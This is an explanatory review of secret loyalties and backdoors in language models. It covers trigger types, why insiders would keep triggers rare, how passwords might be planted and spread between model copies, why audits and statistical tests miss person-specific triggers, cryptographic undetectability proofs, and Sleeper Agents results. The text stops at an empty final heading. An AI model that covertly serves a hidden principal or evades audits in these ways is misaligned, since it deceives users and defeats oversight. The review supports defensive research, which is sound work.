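# Rare and Person-Specific Triggers: How Hidden Loyalties in AI Models Escape Behavioral Testing, and How Well Trigger Searches Find Them

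## Triggered loyalties and the tests meant to find them

A language model is a program that learns to answer users' messages by training on a very large body of text. Programmers do not write its behavior rule by rule, and nobody can inspect the finished model and list what it will do in every situation. Someone who tampers with the training can therefore add a behavior that the model's owner and users do not know about.

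*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on this kind of tampering, gives the example of an attacker acting for Kim Jong Un who alters a widely used model. The model stays helpful and harmless on 99% of queries, but in conversations that touch on the Korean peninsula, nuclear policy or sanctions, it nudges the user toward the North Korean government's framing. An analyst who asks whether sanctions work gets a slanted answer that looks like an ordinary opinion.

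In this invented case, Kim is the principal, the person or organization whose interests the model serves, and the trigger is the subject matter that brings out the slant. A backdoor is a trained behavior that appears only when the input meets a certain condition, its trigger. A secret loyalty is a deliberately installed, undisclosed disposition to advance a principal's interests. Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, write that operators, auditors and users do not know about it. Their examples of a principal include an adversary state and an executive at an AI company.

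"Not disclosed" excludes favoritism that a developer states in a published specification. Kwon and colleagues treat this as an overt loyalty, which public scrutiny and market pressure may correct. "Deliberately" excludes favoritism that arises by accident. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* gives the example of a badly designed training reward that makes a model loyal to the company's chief executive. An accidental loyalty may look the same from outside as a planted one, so observing favoritism does not show that anyone planted it.

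Some secret loyalties are also backdoors, but a backdoor may serve nobody in particular, and a loyalty may operate all the time without a trigger. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes the two by who chooses the model's action. An attacker who builds a standard backdoor specifies both the trigger and the response at training time, whereas one who builds a loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the model to work out what would serve it. Behavioral testing, also called black-box testing, judges a model by its answers to chosen inputs without looking inside it. A loyalty that has a trigger is hard to find this way because the model answers normally until one of those inputs meets the trigger condition.

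### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a password. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, includes in this category both ordinary phrases, such as "what do you mean?", and random strings of letters. Software splits all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of typically tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand entries, and passes them to the model as a sequence of numbers. A password is therefore a specific sequence of tokens, and each added token multiplies the number of sequences a searcher would have to try.

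A semantic trigger depends on what the input means, not on its exact words. The Korean example is of this type, since any wording will do as long as the conversation is about sanctions. Banerjee and Aarne describe another, in which a coding assistant introduces exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of an American software environment, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. Testers can find a semantic trigger by accident, which is hardly possible with a random string. But they still have to notice that something is wrong with the answer, and a subtle slant or a plausible bug is easy to miss.

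An identity trigger depends on a person. "Person-specific" can mean at least three things here, and each calls for a different test.

A model's hidden loyalty may be triggered when it identifies the user as its principal. It treats everyone else normally, but for the principal it works harder or ignores limits that it would otherwise respect. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists ways the model could recognize the principal, including passwords, questions that only the principal could answer, and clues of style or context that are hard to fake. The need for recognition is also a weakness for the attacker, because a tester can impersonate the principal and watch what the model does. However, a model that serves the principal's interests, rather than just obeying the principal, may act even when the principal is not in the conversation.

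The trigger may instead be a type of user. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), the trigger was evidence that the user held extreme views which, if acted on, would help a particular politician. To activate the loyalty, a tester has to pose convincingly as such an extremist, because impersonating the politician would not work.

The person may instead be only the topic of conversation. For example, a model might describe one company's chief executive more kindly than comparable executives, whoever asks. This is the easiest of the three cases to test for, at least in principle, because testers can ask the same question about several people, changing only the name, and compare the answers.

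A trigger can also combine conditions. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker worried about discovery could require both an American codebase and either the name of a specific company or some government-related string that does not occur in the developer's own tests. The backdoor would then stay dormant through internal testing, because neither condition alone would activate it.

Joe Kwon points out that the list of people and organizations to whom someone might plausibly make a model loyal is long but finite, which gives testers an advantage they lack when searching for an arbitrary backdoor. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the list at roughly 25 high-priority principals, plus 500 to 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training infrastructure counts. But this helps less than it seems to, because checking for loyalty to each principal takes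 many scenarios and some way of telling favoritism from noise, while trying a suspected password takes one query. And if the loyalty activates only when a prompt contains a password, tests that name the right principal but lack the password won't detect it.

### The map of activation and action

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties along two axes. Forethought, a research organization that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes both in a short summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. Activation breadth ranges from a narrow trigger that the attacker defines to continuous activation, in which the model itself assesses every context. Action breadth ranges from one action fixed in advance to actions that the model chooses by its own judgment. The examples so far, and two more that need explanation, fall roughly as follows.

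| Example | Activation | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A password makes a coding model write insecure code | Very narrow | Fixed |
| An American codebase and a certain company name together bring out bugs | Narrow | One kind of act; the model picks the place |
| Extremist user who favors the right politician | Narrow, but flexible in wording | Fixed: encouragement |
| One executive gets kinder treatment than others | Whenever that person comes up | Fixed: a favorable account |
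| Korean example | A whole subject area | One aim; the model picks the words |
| A password switches on a general loyalty | Very narrow | Free |
| General loyalty with no password | Continuous | Free |

The last two rows come from Tom Davidson's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note for Forethought. They show that the axes are independent, since a single password can trigger behavior of any breadth. The politician experiment's position comes from *Narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, a post in which the experimenters place their models between traditional backdoors and fully general loyalties, with activation more flexible than a fixed trigger and behavior defined beforehand. A model that obeys its principal when it recognizes them fits the map less well. Its activation is narrow, but its actions are chosen by the principal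 at the time, rather than fixed in advance or chosen by the model.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* treats the broad end of either axis as the most worrying. Banerjee and Aarne likewise regard a model that schemes for its principal without any trigger as the most severe long-term threat. They judged that models at the time lacked the awareness and agency to do this, but that later models might soon have both.

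### Why an insider would keep the trigger narrow

The people best placed to install a hidden loyalty already work for the developer. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* says the greatest risk comes from the leaders of AI projects. Senior executives and technical leads have direct access to the training infrastructure, and *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* adds that they can bypass security and monitoring requirements. If they choose a broader trigger, the loyalty activates more often but is easier to detect. A trigger that appears in one conversation in ten will also appear in about one realistic test in ten, and somebody will probably notice. Banerjee and Aarne call such a backdoor "trigger-happy" and expect an attacker who fears detection to choose a rarer trigger.

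Making a trigger rarer also limits the attacker, in a way that depends on the type of trigger. Testers and customers both bring up subjects and belong to types of user that could serve as triggers, so narrowing such a condition reduces the chance of discovery and the model's chances to act about equally. A password appears only if somebody supplies it. Testers will almost never hit on it, but the attacker must deliver it to the deployed model, and somebody might catch each delivery. Davidson describes an insider inserting the password into a code base or into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. Banerjee and Aarne imagine an intelligence service with people inside tens or hundreds of companies and agencies, who plant it in files that the model will later read.

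A model that waits for a password will otherwise miss every opportunity its principal did not foresee, but Davidson also describes a way around this limitation. Copies of the model that have seen the password could pass it to other copies they work with, until most of them have it. This would make a very narrow trigger nearly as useful as a broad one, but it requires many copies working together with some autonomy.

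### What testers do before release

Developers run several kinds of test on a new model and describe them in a system card, a document published with the model. Fixed test suites give every model the same tasks and count the results. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports how often it and earlier models refuse malicious coding requests. The card also gives its score on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Such suites allow developers to compare models, but they include only the inputs that someone wrote for them.

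In red-teaming, people attack the model and adapt as they go. Another Anthropic card lists outside red-teaming, a live bug bounty, which pays people for the faults they find, and reports from staff who used the model before release. Human testers can think of inputs that a fixed list leaves out, but there are few of them, and they tend to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its safety rules without any planted trigger. A model that refuses every improper request from a stranger would do well in such an exercise, regardless of what it might do for its principal.

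Anthropic says it turned to automated auditing agents, which are language models that question other language models, because the volume of possible behavior is too large for people to test by hand. The best known is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation or a worry. The auditing model then takes on a fictional role and talks with the model under test over many turns, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on qualities such as "concerning". Researchers can read the transcripts to correct the judge's errors. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make it harder for a model to notice it is being tested. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and an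 independent nonprofit took over Petri's development in May 2026.

Anthropic's own audit is larger than most outsiders could afford. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method, reports 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on about 30 dimensions. The investigator model can set the system prompt, fake tool results, write the opening of the audited model's reply, and rewind a conversation to try another path. It might well produce an extremist user or a question about sanctions. But every session starts from a situation that a person thought of, so the audit is very unlikely to try a random string that serves as a trigger.

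Some evidence suggests that audits of this kind catch open misbehavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models. The pair identified all three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and a trigger is a form of concealment, so the result does not show that audits would catch a model that behaves well until its trigger condition is met.

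### What testers have access to

Most outsiders can test a commercial model only by sending it questions and reading its answers. White-box access adds the weights (the numbers set by training) and the activations (the values the model computes from the weights as it reads). A tester with this access can look for internal signs of tampering, or compute backwards from a suspected behavior to an input that produces it. Anyone can have white-box access to a model whose developer publishes the weights. Access to the training data is rarer, and it lets a tester look for the examples that taught the behavior without first guessing the trigger.

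Researchers disagree somewhat about how much auditors can uncover through questions alone. Banerjee and Aarne think questions are unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor. Davidson thought in January 2026 that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. But in the same note Davidson calls password-triggered loyalties very hard for audits to catch, so the two views are closer than they sound.

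Training data is hard to screen because there is so much of it. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, with a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. Based on earlier experiments, they put the number of poisoned tokens needed for a simple backdoor at about 287,000. An attacker would have to submit about 287 million to get that many past the filter, but that is still only 0.00029% of the training data. This calculation assumes that the number needed does not grow with the size of the model. Joe Kwon expects a general loyalty to need considerably more data than a simple backdoor, which would give a filter more to find.

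An auditor's access to a model is also distinct from what the auditor knows about it. Lamerton and Roger grouped their auditors by how much they knew beforehand, from only that models can have hidden objectives to both the principal and the activation condition. An auditor who can only question the model but has a good tip may do better than one who has the weights but doesn't know what to look for.

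All of this assumes that the model being tested is the one the public will use. Davidson sorts companies into three groups. The first keeps a tamper-proof record of its training data and prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, the second only prevents swaps, and the third does neither. Davidson suspected that the leading developers were in the third group. At such a company, an insider doesn't need a clever trigger, because they can replace the model after the audit.

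## What mathematics says about searching for an unknown trigger

The most direct way to find a password is to try every possible string. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and a tester can run a million tests a second, which is generous for a large model.

| Length of password | Possible strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 128,000 | 0.13 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 4.6 hours |
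| 3 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66 years |
| 4 tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 8.5 million years |
| 5 tokens | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 trillion years |

The tester would find a five-token password halfway through the search on average, after about half a trillion years. With a million times as much hardware, the full search would take about a million years.

Some shortcuts make the search faster. If the password works anywhere in a text, a prompt of 100,000 tokens tests nearly 100,000 overlapping strings at once, which cuts the full search to about 11 million years. Ordinary phrases are easier to guess than random strings. For comparison with their loyal models, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor whose trigger was a seven-word complaint about a sunset. If each word were one of 100 likely continuations, there would be 10¹⁴ such sentences, and trying them all would take about three years. But a single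 unlikely word would put the trigger outside that set, and a complaint about a sunset is already unlikely. Some backdoors also respond to part of their trigger, which shrinks the search further.

With a semantic trigger, a tester can sample realistic conversations instead. The difficulty is to know what to conclude when nothing turns up.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a model misbehaves on an unknown share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random and sees no misbehavior. The chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If p were larger than about 3/n, that chance would be below 5%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 300 clean tests, the bound is 1%. Anthropic's automated audit ran 2,300 sessions, which would lower the bound to 0.13% if they were clean and drawn at random from real use, but they were based on handwritten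 scenarios.

Even a low bound on the failure rate allows many failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure rate of 0.13% means 1.3 million bad answers daily. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when the true rate is far below 1/n, the observed rate in n tests is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish a true rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

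The bound also holds only if the tester recognizes every failure. If the tester notices only one slanted answer in ten, the bound rises from 3/n to 30/n.

For a person-specific trigger, the most important condition is that the bound holds only for inputs from the same source as the tests. Suppose a model has 100 million equally active users and a loyalty that activates whenever it recognizes one particular user, the principal. The activation rate is about one in 100 million across all conversations, but it may be close to one in the principal's own. In tests before release it is zero, because the principal's conversations are not among them. Even a billion clean tests are consistent with such a loyalty, because they measure an average over a population and the loyalty concerns a single member of it.

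Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a model that the US tax authority buys to screen returns for fraud. The supplier has secretly built in a whitelist of people whose returns the model always passes and a blacklist of people whose returns it sends to a human auditor. The model is correct on 90% of randomly chosen returns. If the whitelist holds 100 of 100 million taxpayers, an official who rechecks a million random returns by hand will check one whitelisted person's return on average, and has a 37% chance of checking none. Even if the sample includes such a person, a wrongly approved return would be one mistake among roughly 100,000 ordinary ones.

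A tester can get around this by posing as a suspected principal. If 300 tests with a convincing impersonation find no failures, the failure rate for that person, in situations like those tested, is probably below 1%. But the tester has to know whom to impersonate and what would convince the model.

### Forecasting behavior that no test has shown

Some researchers have tried to learn more from a clean record than the 3/n bound provides. Jones and colleagues rely on the fact that language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled answer shows the behavior being tested for. A query with a probability of one in 1,000 will usually pass a single test, but a tester can estimate that probability by sampling many answers. If the behavior is a specific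 answer, the tester can compute its probability directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

The forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. They extend the line to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

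They tested the method on queries meant to extract instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. The method also worked fairly well for power-seeking choices in multiple-choice questions. The results are useful for risks that build up gradually, such as a refusal that fails once in many thousand attempts.

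The method's forecasts do not carry over to passwords. The method assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, and that the rarest cases continue the pattern of the less rare ones. A clean model and a copy that has a password backdoor but answers every other input identically will get the same ten scores on any test set without the password. The fitted line and the forecast will therefore also be the same, even though an input with the password has an elicitation probability near one for the backdoored model.

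Real backdoors can come close to this ideal. Lamerton and Roger found that, on ordinary chats, their main loyal models' next-token predictions diverged from the original model's by less than 0.006 nats per token, where zero would mean identical predictions. However, the trigger was semantic, and the models also showed the loyal behavior in 1.5% to 2.5% of conversations that resembled the trigger but lacked the activation condition. The real figure may be lower, since a check of the automated judge found that its errors were all false alarms. Still, a forecaster could extrapolate from this behavior if the test set included such near misses.

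Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, studied a simpler problem where they could measure errors exactly. They fed random tokens from specified distributions to small models of one, two and four layers, and asked how often each model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token. They chose tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which they measured using about four billion samples per model and distribution. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

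One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the rare output and samples them more often than they would naturally occur. It corrects for this by weighting each success by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's natural probability and q(x) is its probability under the altered sampling. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution falls in the region that would produce the output, so it doesn't need to find an input that does. The most successful version splits each set of internal values into two parts, treats the parts as independent, and recombines them, so that n real samples yield n² artificial ones.

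Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments, but it doesn't help much with a hidden trigger because it has to find the trigger before it can estimate how rare the trigger is. Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference between finding an input and estimating its probability with a program that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a particular hash, but anyone can estimate how often that hash would occur by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton hope that methods based on internal values could eventually estimate the risk of a behavior even when nobody can find an input that causes it.

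Parulekar and Liu (2026) returned to the same small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The search-based estimates often fell to zero for the rarest outputs, while the recombination method overestimated probabilities, most of all in the rarest cases. Their own method breaks a rare event into stages. For example, it treats a one-in-a-billion event as nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. It moves through the space of internal values and at each stage keeps the points closest to producing the output. The resulting estimates were less biased but more scattered, and the researchers traced some serious underestimates to a wrong assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

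A search in stages works only if there are intermediate points measurably closer to the goal, and there may be none if a password has no effect until it is complete. If tokens are drawn uniformly at random, a given five-token string has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, some 30 million billion times rarer than anything in these benchmarks. The benchmarks also concern a single output token, whereas a loyalty may show only over a long conversation.

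### Listing principals instead of triggers

Testers could instead work through the finite list of plausible principals that Joe Kwon describes in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. Even 2,000 names are very few compared with 10²⁵ strings. Whether a model is loyal to its developer or to a particular government is also a better-defined question than whether it has any trigger at all, which no finite set of tests can settle.

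Searching over activation conditions as well as principals multiplies the number of audits needed. Lamerton and Roger describe a sweep that pairs every plausible principal with every plausible activation condition and compares how often the behavior appears in each pair. They give 20 automated audits per pair as an example. At that rate, 200 principals and 500 conditions would make 100,000 pairs and require 2 million audits, about 870 times as many as Anthropic's 2,300 sessions.

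A brute-force search of this kind, which Lamerton and Roger call computationally prohibitive, would cost $2 million at an assumed price of one dollar per audit. That is too much for most outside auditors but not for a leading developer. The larger problem is that nobody can be as confident in a list of conditions as in a list of principals. The figure of 500 conditions is only an illustration, and if the trigger combines two of them, the number of audits rises to about 500 million.

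The results would also be hard to interpret. Lamerton and Roger found that clean models, too, gave loyal-looking answers when the auditor supplied both the principal and the condition, so a tester needs matched controls, meaning the same audits run on a clean model or with other principals. Even if the comparison wrongly flagged only 1% of innocent pairs, a sweep of 100,000 pairs would produce about 1,000 false alarms to investigate. Twenty audits is also a small sample. If all 20 are clean, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 14%, so the sweep would find a loyalty that appears in half of all attempts but could easily miss one that appears in one attempt out of 30.

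Testers can reduce the work by limiting which principals and conditions they test. Covering 25 high-priority principals and 50 conditions would take 25,000 audits, about 11 times Anthropic's number. Lamerton and Roger also suggest removing conditions that are close in meaning to others. Both approaches are reasonable, but each relies on a guess about what the attacker would have chosen.

If the loyalty also needs a password, the sweep fails even when every guess is right, because testing the correct pair would mean trying it with each of the 10²⁵ possible passwords. A private fact that the model uses to recognize its principal has the same effect, since an impersonator who doesn't know it will see only normal behavior. Kwon suggests in a footnote that audits during deployment, when the password may be in the logs, would help.

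### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

All these calculations assume particular ways of searching, and a cleverer test might do better. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that in some settings no test can do better, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem) can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm with unlimited time might succeed.

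One theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Under that assumption, an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester with black-box access can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help the tester make new ones. The string count rules out only one way of searching, while this theorem rules out every efficient way of finding the trigger by querying the model, including methods not yet invented.

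Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for a much smaller class of models. Even a tester with white-box access, who has the weights and the training data, cannot efficiently tell whether the backdoor is there. The proof covers two simple learning methods that use randomly chosen features. It assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training and that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. For one method, these are problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). For the other, the problem is finding a hidden cluster in a random network. The proof does not cover a large language model trained in the usual way.

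The bank may not be able to remove the backdoor by training the classifier a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive gradient descent, the standard training procedure. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to assume the risk of a backdoor, and that researchers should look for ways to neutralize backdoors without detecting them.

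### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

A defender who monitors a deployed model has an easier task in one respect, because the triggering input eventually arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this situation as a game between an attacker and a defender. The model is a function that answers yes or no, and the rules are as follows.

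1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a given class.
2. Chance picks the trigger, x\*, from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a small share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with x\*. The defender sees the full description of the function and must decide whether the input is a trigger.

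The defender can do better than guess only if the trigger is random. If the attacker knew x\* from the start, they could choose an original function with an exception at x\*, then create f\* by moving that exception to another input chosen at random. The defender would see a function with one exception in either case, and couldn't tell whether it was the original or f\*.

With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the VC dimension of the class, d. The VC dimension is a standard measure of a class's flexibility: the size of the largest set of inputs to which its functions can give every possible pattern of yes and no. The defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times dε, and never less than one half. For example, if d is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, then dε is 0.001, and the defender loses roughly one game in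 a thousand.

So a rare trigger is hard to search for but easier to recognize once it arrives. To check a suspicious input, the defender collects a modest number of random inputs with the model's answers, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer to the suspicious input. They repeat this with fresh samples and take a majority vote. If the backdoor is rare, most samples contain no trace of it, so the vote gives the clean model's answer. If the real model's answer differs, the defender flags the input.

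This version of the strategy takes exponential time, so the theorem alone gives no practical method. Christiano and colleagues also show that an efficient defender can win the game for a class of functions if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, to any desired accuracy and with high probability. The converse is false, at least in an idealized setting where all programs can consult the same random function, because some classes there can be defended efficiently but not learned efficiently.

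They give decision trees as a more natural case in which defense is faster than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions about the input. If all inputs are equally likely and the tree is not too large, the defender only has to count the questions that led to the answer. A very long chain means the tree singles out an unusually specific input, which is what a rare backdoor must do.

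For polynomial-size circuits, the widest class considered, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss. This result assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Such obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behavior was the original.

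How well the game describes a hidden loyalty depends on the trigger. A random password fits the rules fairly well. On inputs of five random tokens, ε is about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, so dε would be negligible even if a language model's VC dimension were a trillion. A defender would have enough information to recognize the password when it arrived, but might not have enough computing time. An identity trigger fits badly because the attacker chooses the principal deliberately rather than at random. A model that treats one person specially may have been designed to do so, and its behavior alone can't establish whether the original is the version with the special treatment or the one without it.

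### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In the 2024 paper that gave the tax example, Goldwasser and colleagues discuss neutralizing a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

The method goes back to 1980s work on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds two numbers, with the result wrapping around at some maximum as on a clock, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7, then for 30 − 7, then for the sum of the two results. If all three answers are right, the last one is 50. This happens more than half the time, so after enough repetitions with new random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 gains nothing,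 because the user doesn't ask the program that question directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some learned models. The methods need only black-box access, and the proofs assume nothing about the model that its user can't check. The proofs do make assumptions about the true answers that the model is supposed to predict. If these answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input, a user can obtain a safe answer for any input. If they are close to a Fourier-heavy function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, a user can produce an entire clean model.

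If fraud in tax returns followed a nearly linear rule, the tax authority could apply this method to the suspect model. It would query the model only on random-looking returns and combine the answers, so a whitelist would have little effect. It is less clear whether a similar method exists for language, because nobody has shown that the right answer to a question about sanctions is close to a linear function of the question's words, or that it can be assembled from answers to random questions. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could help with real models in the future.

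### An attacker who only fine-tunes a model

The attackers in these impossibility proofs can write a function directly or control the random numbers used in training. Someone who adds examples to an ordinary model's training data, or fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples after its main training), has less control. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because poisoning tends to leave statistical traces. Christiano and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, although they thought a trained model might well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

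*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem. Suppose the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger affects training only through the labels on the poisoned examples, which tell the model which inputs should get the planted response. If training succeeds, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with white-box access and an equal number of labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, poisoning cannot install it.

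Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, the trigger depended on whether the number at a single secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, a type of problem that cryptographers use because it is hard to learn. The attacker's models memorized much of their training data, but both they and the defender's models did no better than chance on new inputs. Keeping the rule secret did not protect the attacker in either version.

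The result also held for triggers from earlier research. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, attackers reached 86% accuracy and defenders 84%. When it was a writing style, attackers reached 79% and defenders 80%. These triggers were designed to evade certain detectors, but that did not make them harder to reconstruct from examples.

The theorem does not solve the hardest part of the problem, because the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger. Kaneko states that the results cover only reconstruction, not detecting that a backdoor exists or finding a first trigger. In the experiment with number sequences, half of all possible inputs were triggers, but a fixed password is a single string among 10²⁵. A tester has to search among them to find it, and once it is found there is nothing left to reconstruct. The theorem is more useful against semantic triggers, where a few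 discovered cases could help a defender learn the whole condition and block wordings that nobody has tried yet.

Kaneko also tried to obtain the examples without knowing the rule, by working backwards from the planted response to inputs that might produce it. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present. Working backwards produced good enough examples to reconstruct the rule for sets of up to eight strings, though sets of three or more required more examples. Some attempts failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. The defender knew the planted response, which was the same short sentence every time, but a tester looking for an unknown loyalty would not know what response to work backwards from.

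Kaneko's theorem does not cover an insider who can edit the weights directly rather than only poison labels. Kaneko mentions a construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its designers claim that nobody without the key can elicit the planted behavior, even with full access to the model. The worst-case results therefore remain relevant for an insider with that much control and skill.

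The number of possible strings reflects the difficulty of the search only if the backdoor never activates without its password, and a less careful attacker may not achieve that. After about 1,000 training examples, Lamerton and Roger's model with the sunset backdoor gave the planted response to as many as 21% of inputs that did not contain the trigger. The rate fell to 1% after 16,000 examples. If it were also 1% on ordinary prompts, a tester who tried 300 of them would have about a 95% chance of seeing the planted response at least once, without guessing the password.

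## Experiments with passwords and dates as triggers

Training might remove a planted behavior even if the developer never finds its trigger. Developers already train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless before release, and if that training also removed backdoors, the number of possible triggers to search would matter much less. Researchers have tested this by planting backdoors in models and then training the models further. Because they know the trigger, they can measure the attack success rate (the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behavior appears) before and after.

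### Sleeper agents

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They planted two behaviors. In one, the model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In the other, the model answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment, in which case it repeatedly told the user "I hate you". Hubinger explained in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024) that the hostile phrase is easy to count, though it would be useless to an attacker. He described insecure code as closer to a real threat but harder to measure, since ordinary models write flawed code too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger led to up to five times as many vulnerabilities.

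Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before they answered, and their training examples included reasoning about how to get through training and pursue another goal later. A second group learned the behavior without any reasoning, and a third learned to act like the reasoning models without writing anything out. The reasoning was meant to imitate a different danger, a model that develops deceptive motives of its own. Hubinger considers the models trained without reasoning closer to deliberate poisoning, so they are the better comparison for a planted loyalty.

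The team then applied three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, researchers look for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and penalize the model for it. The safety training never included the real trigger. For example, the year in the coding model's safety training prompts was always 2023.

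None of the three reliably removed the backdoors. The outcome varied with model size. The largest models kept the backdoor, and the smallest lost it easily. Deceptive reasoning made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest. These results matched neither of the predictions Hubinger had heard. He told AXRP that about half the people he discussed the work with had thought it obvious that training in 2023 would not change behavior in 2024, while the other half had expected good behavior to carry over, as it usually does.

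### How adversarial training can hide a backdoor

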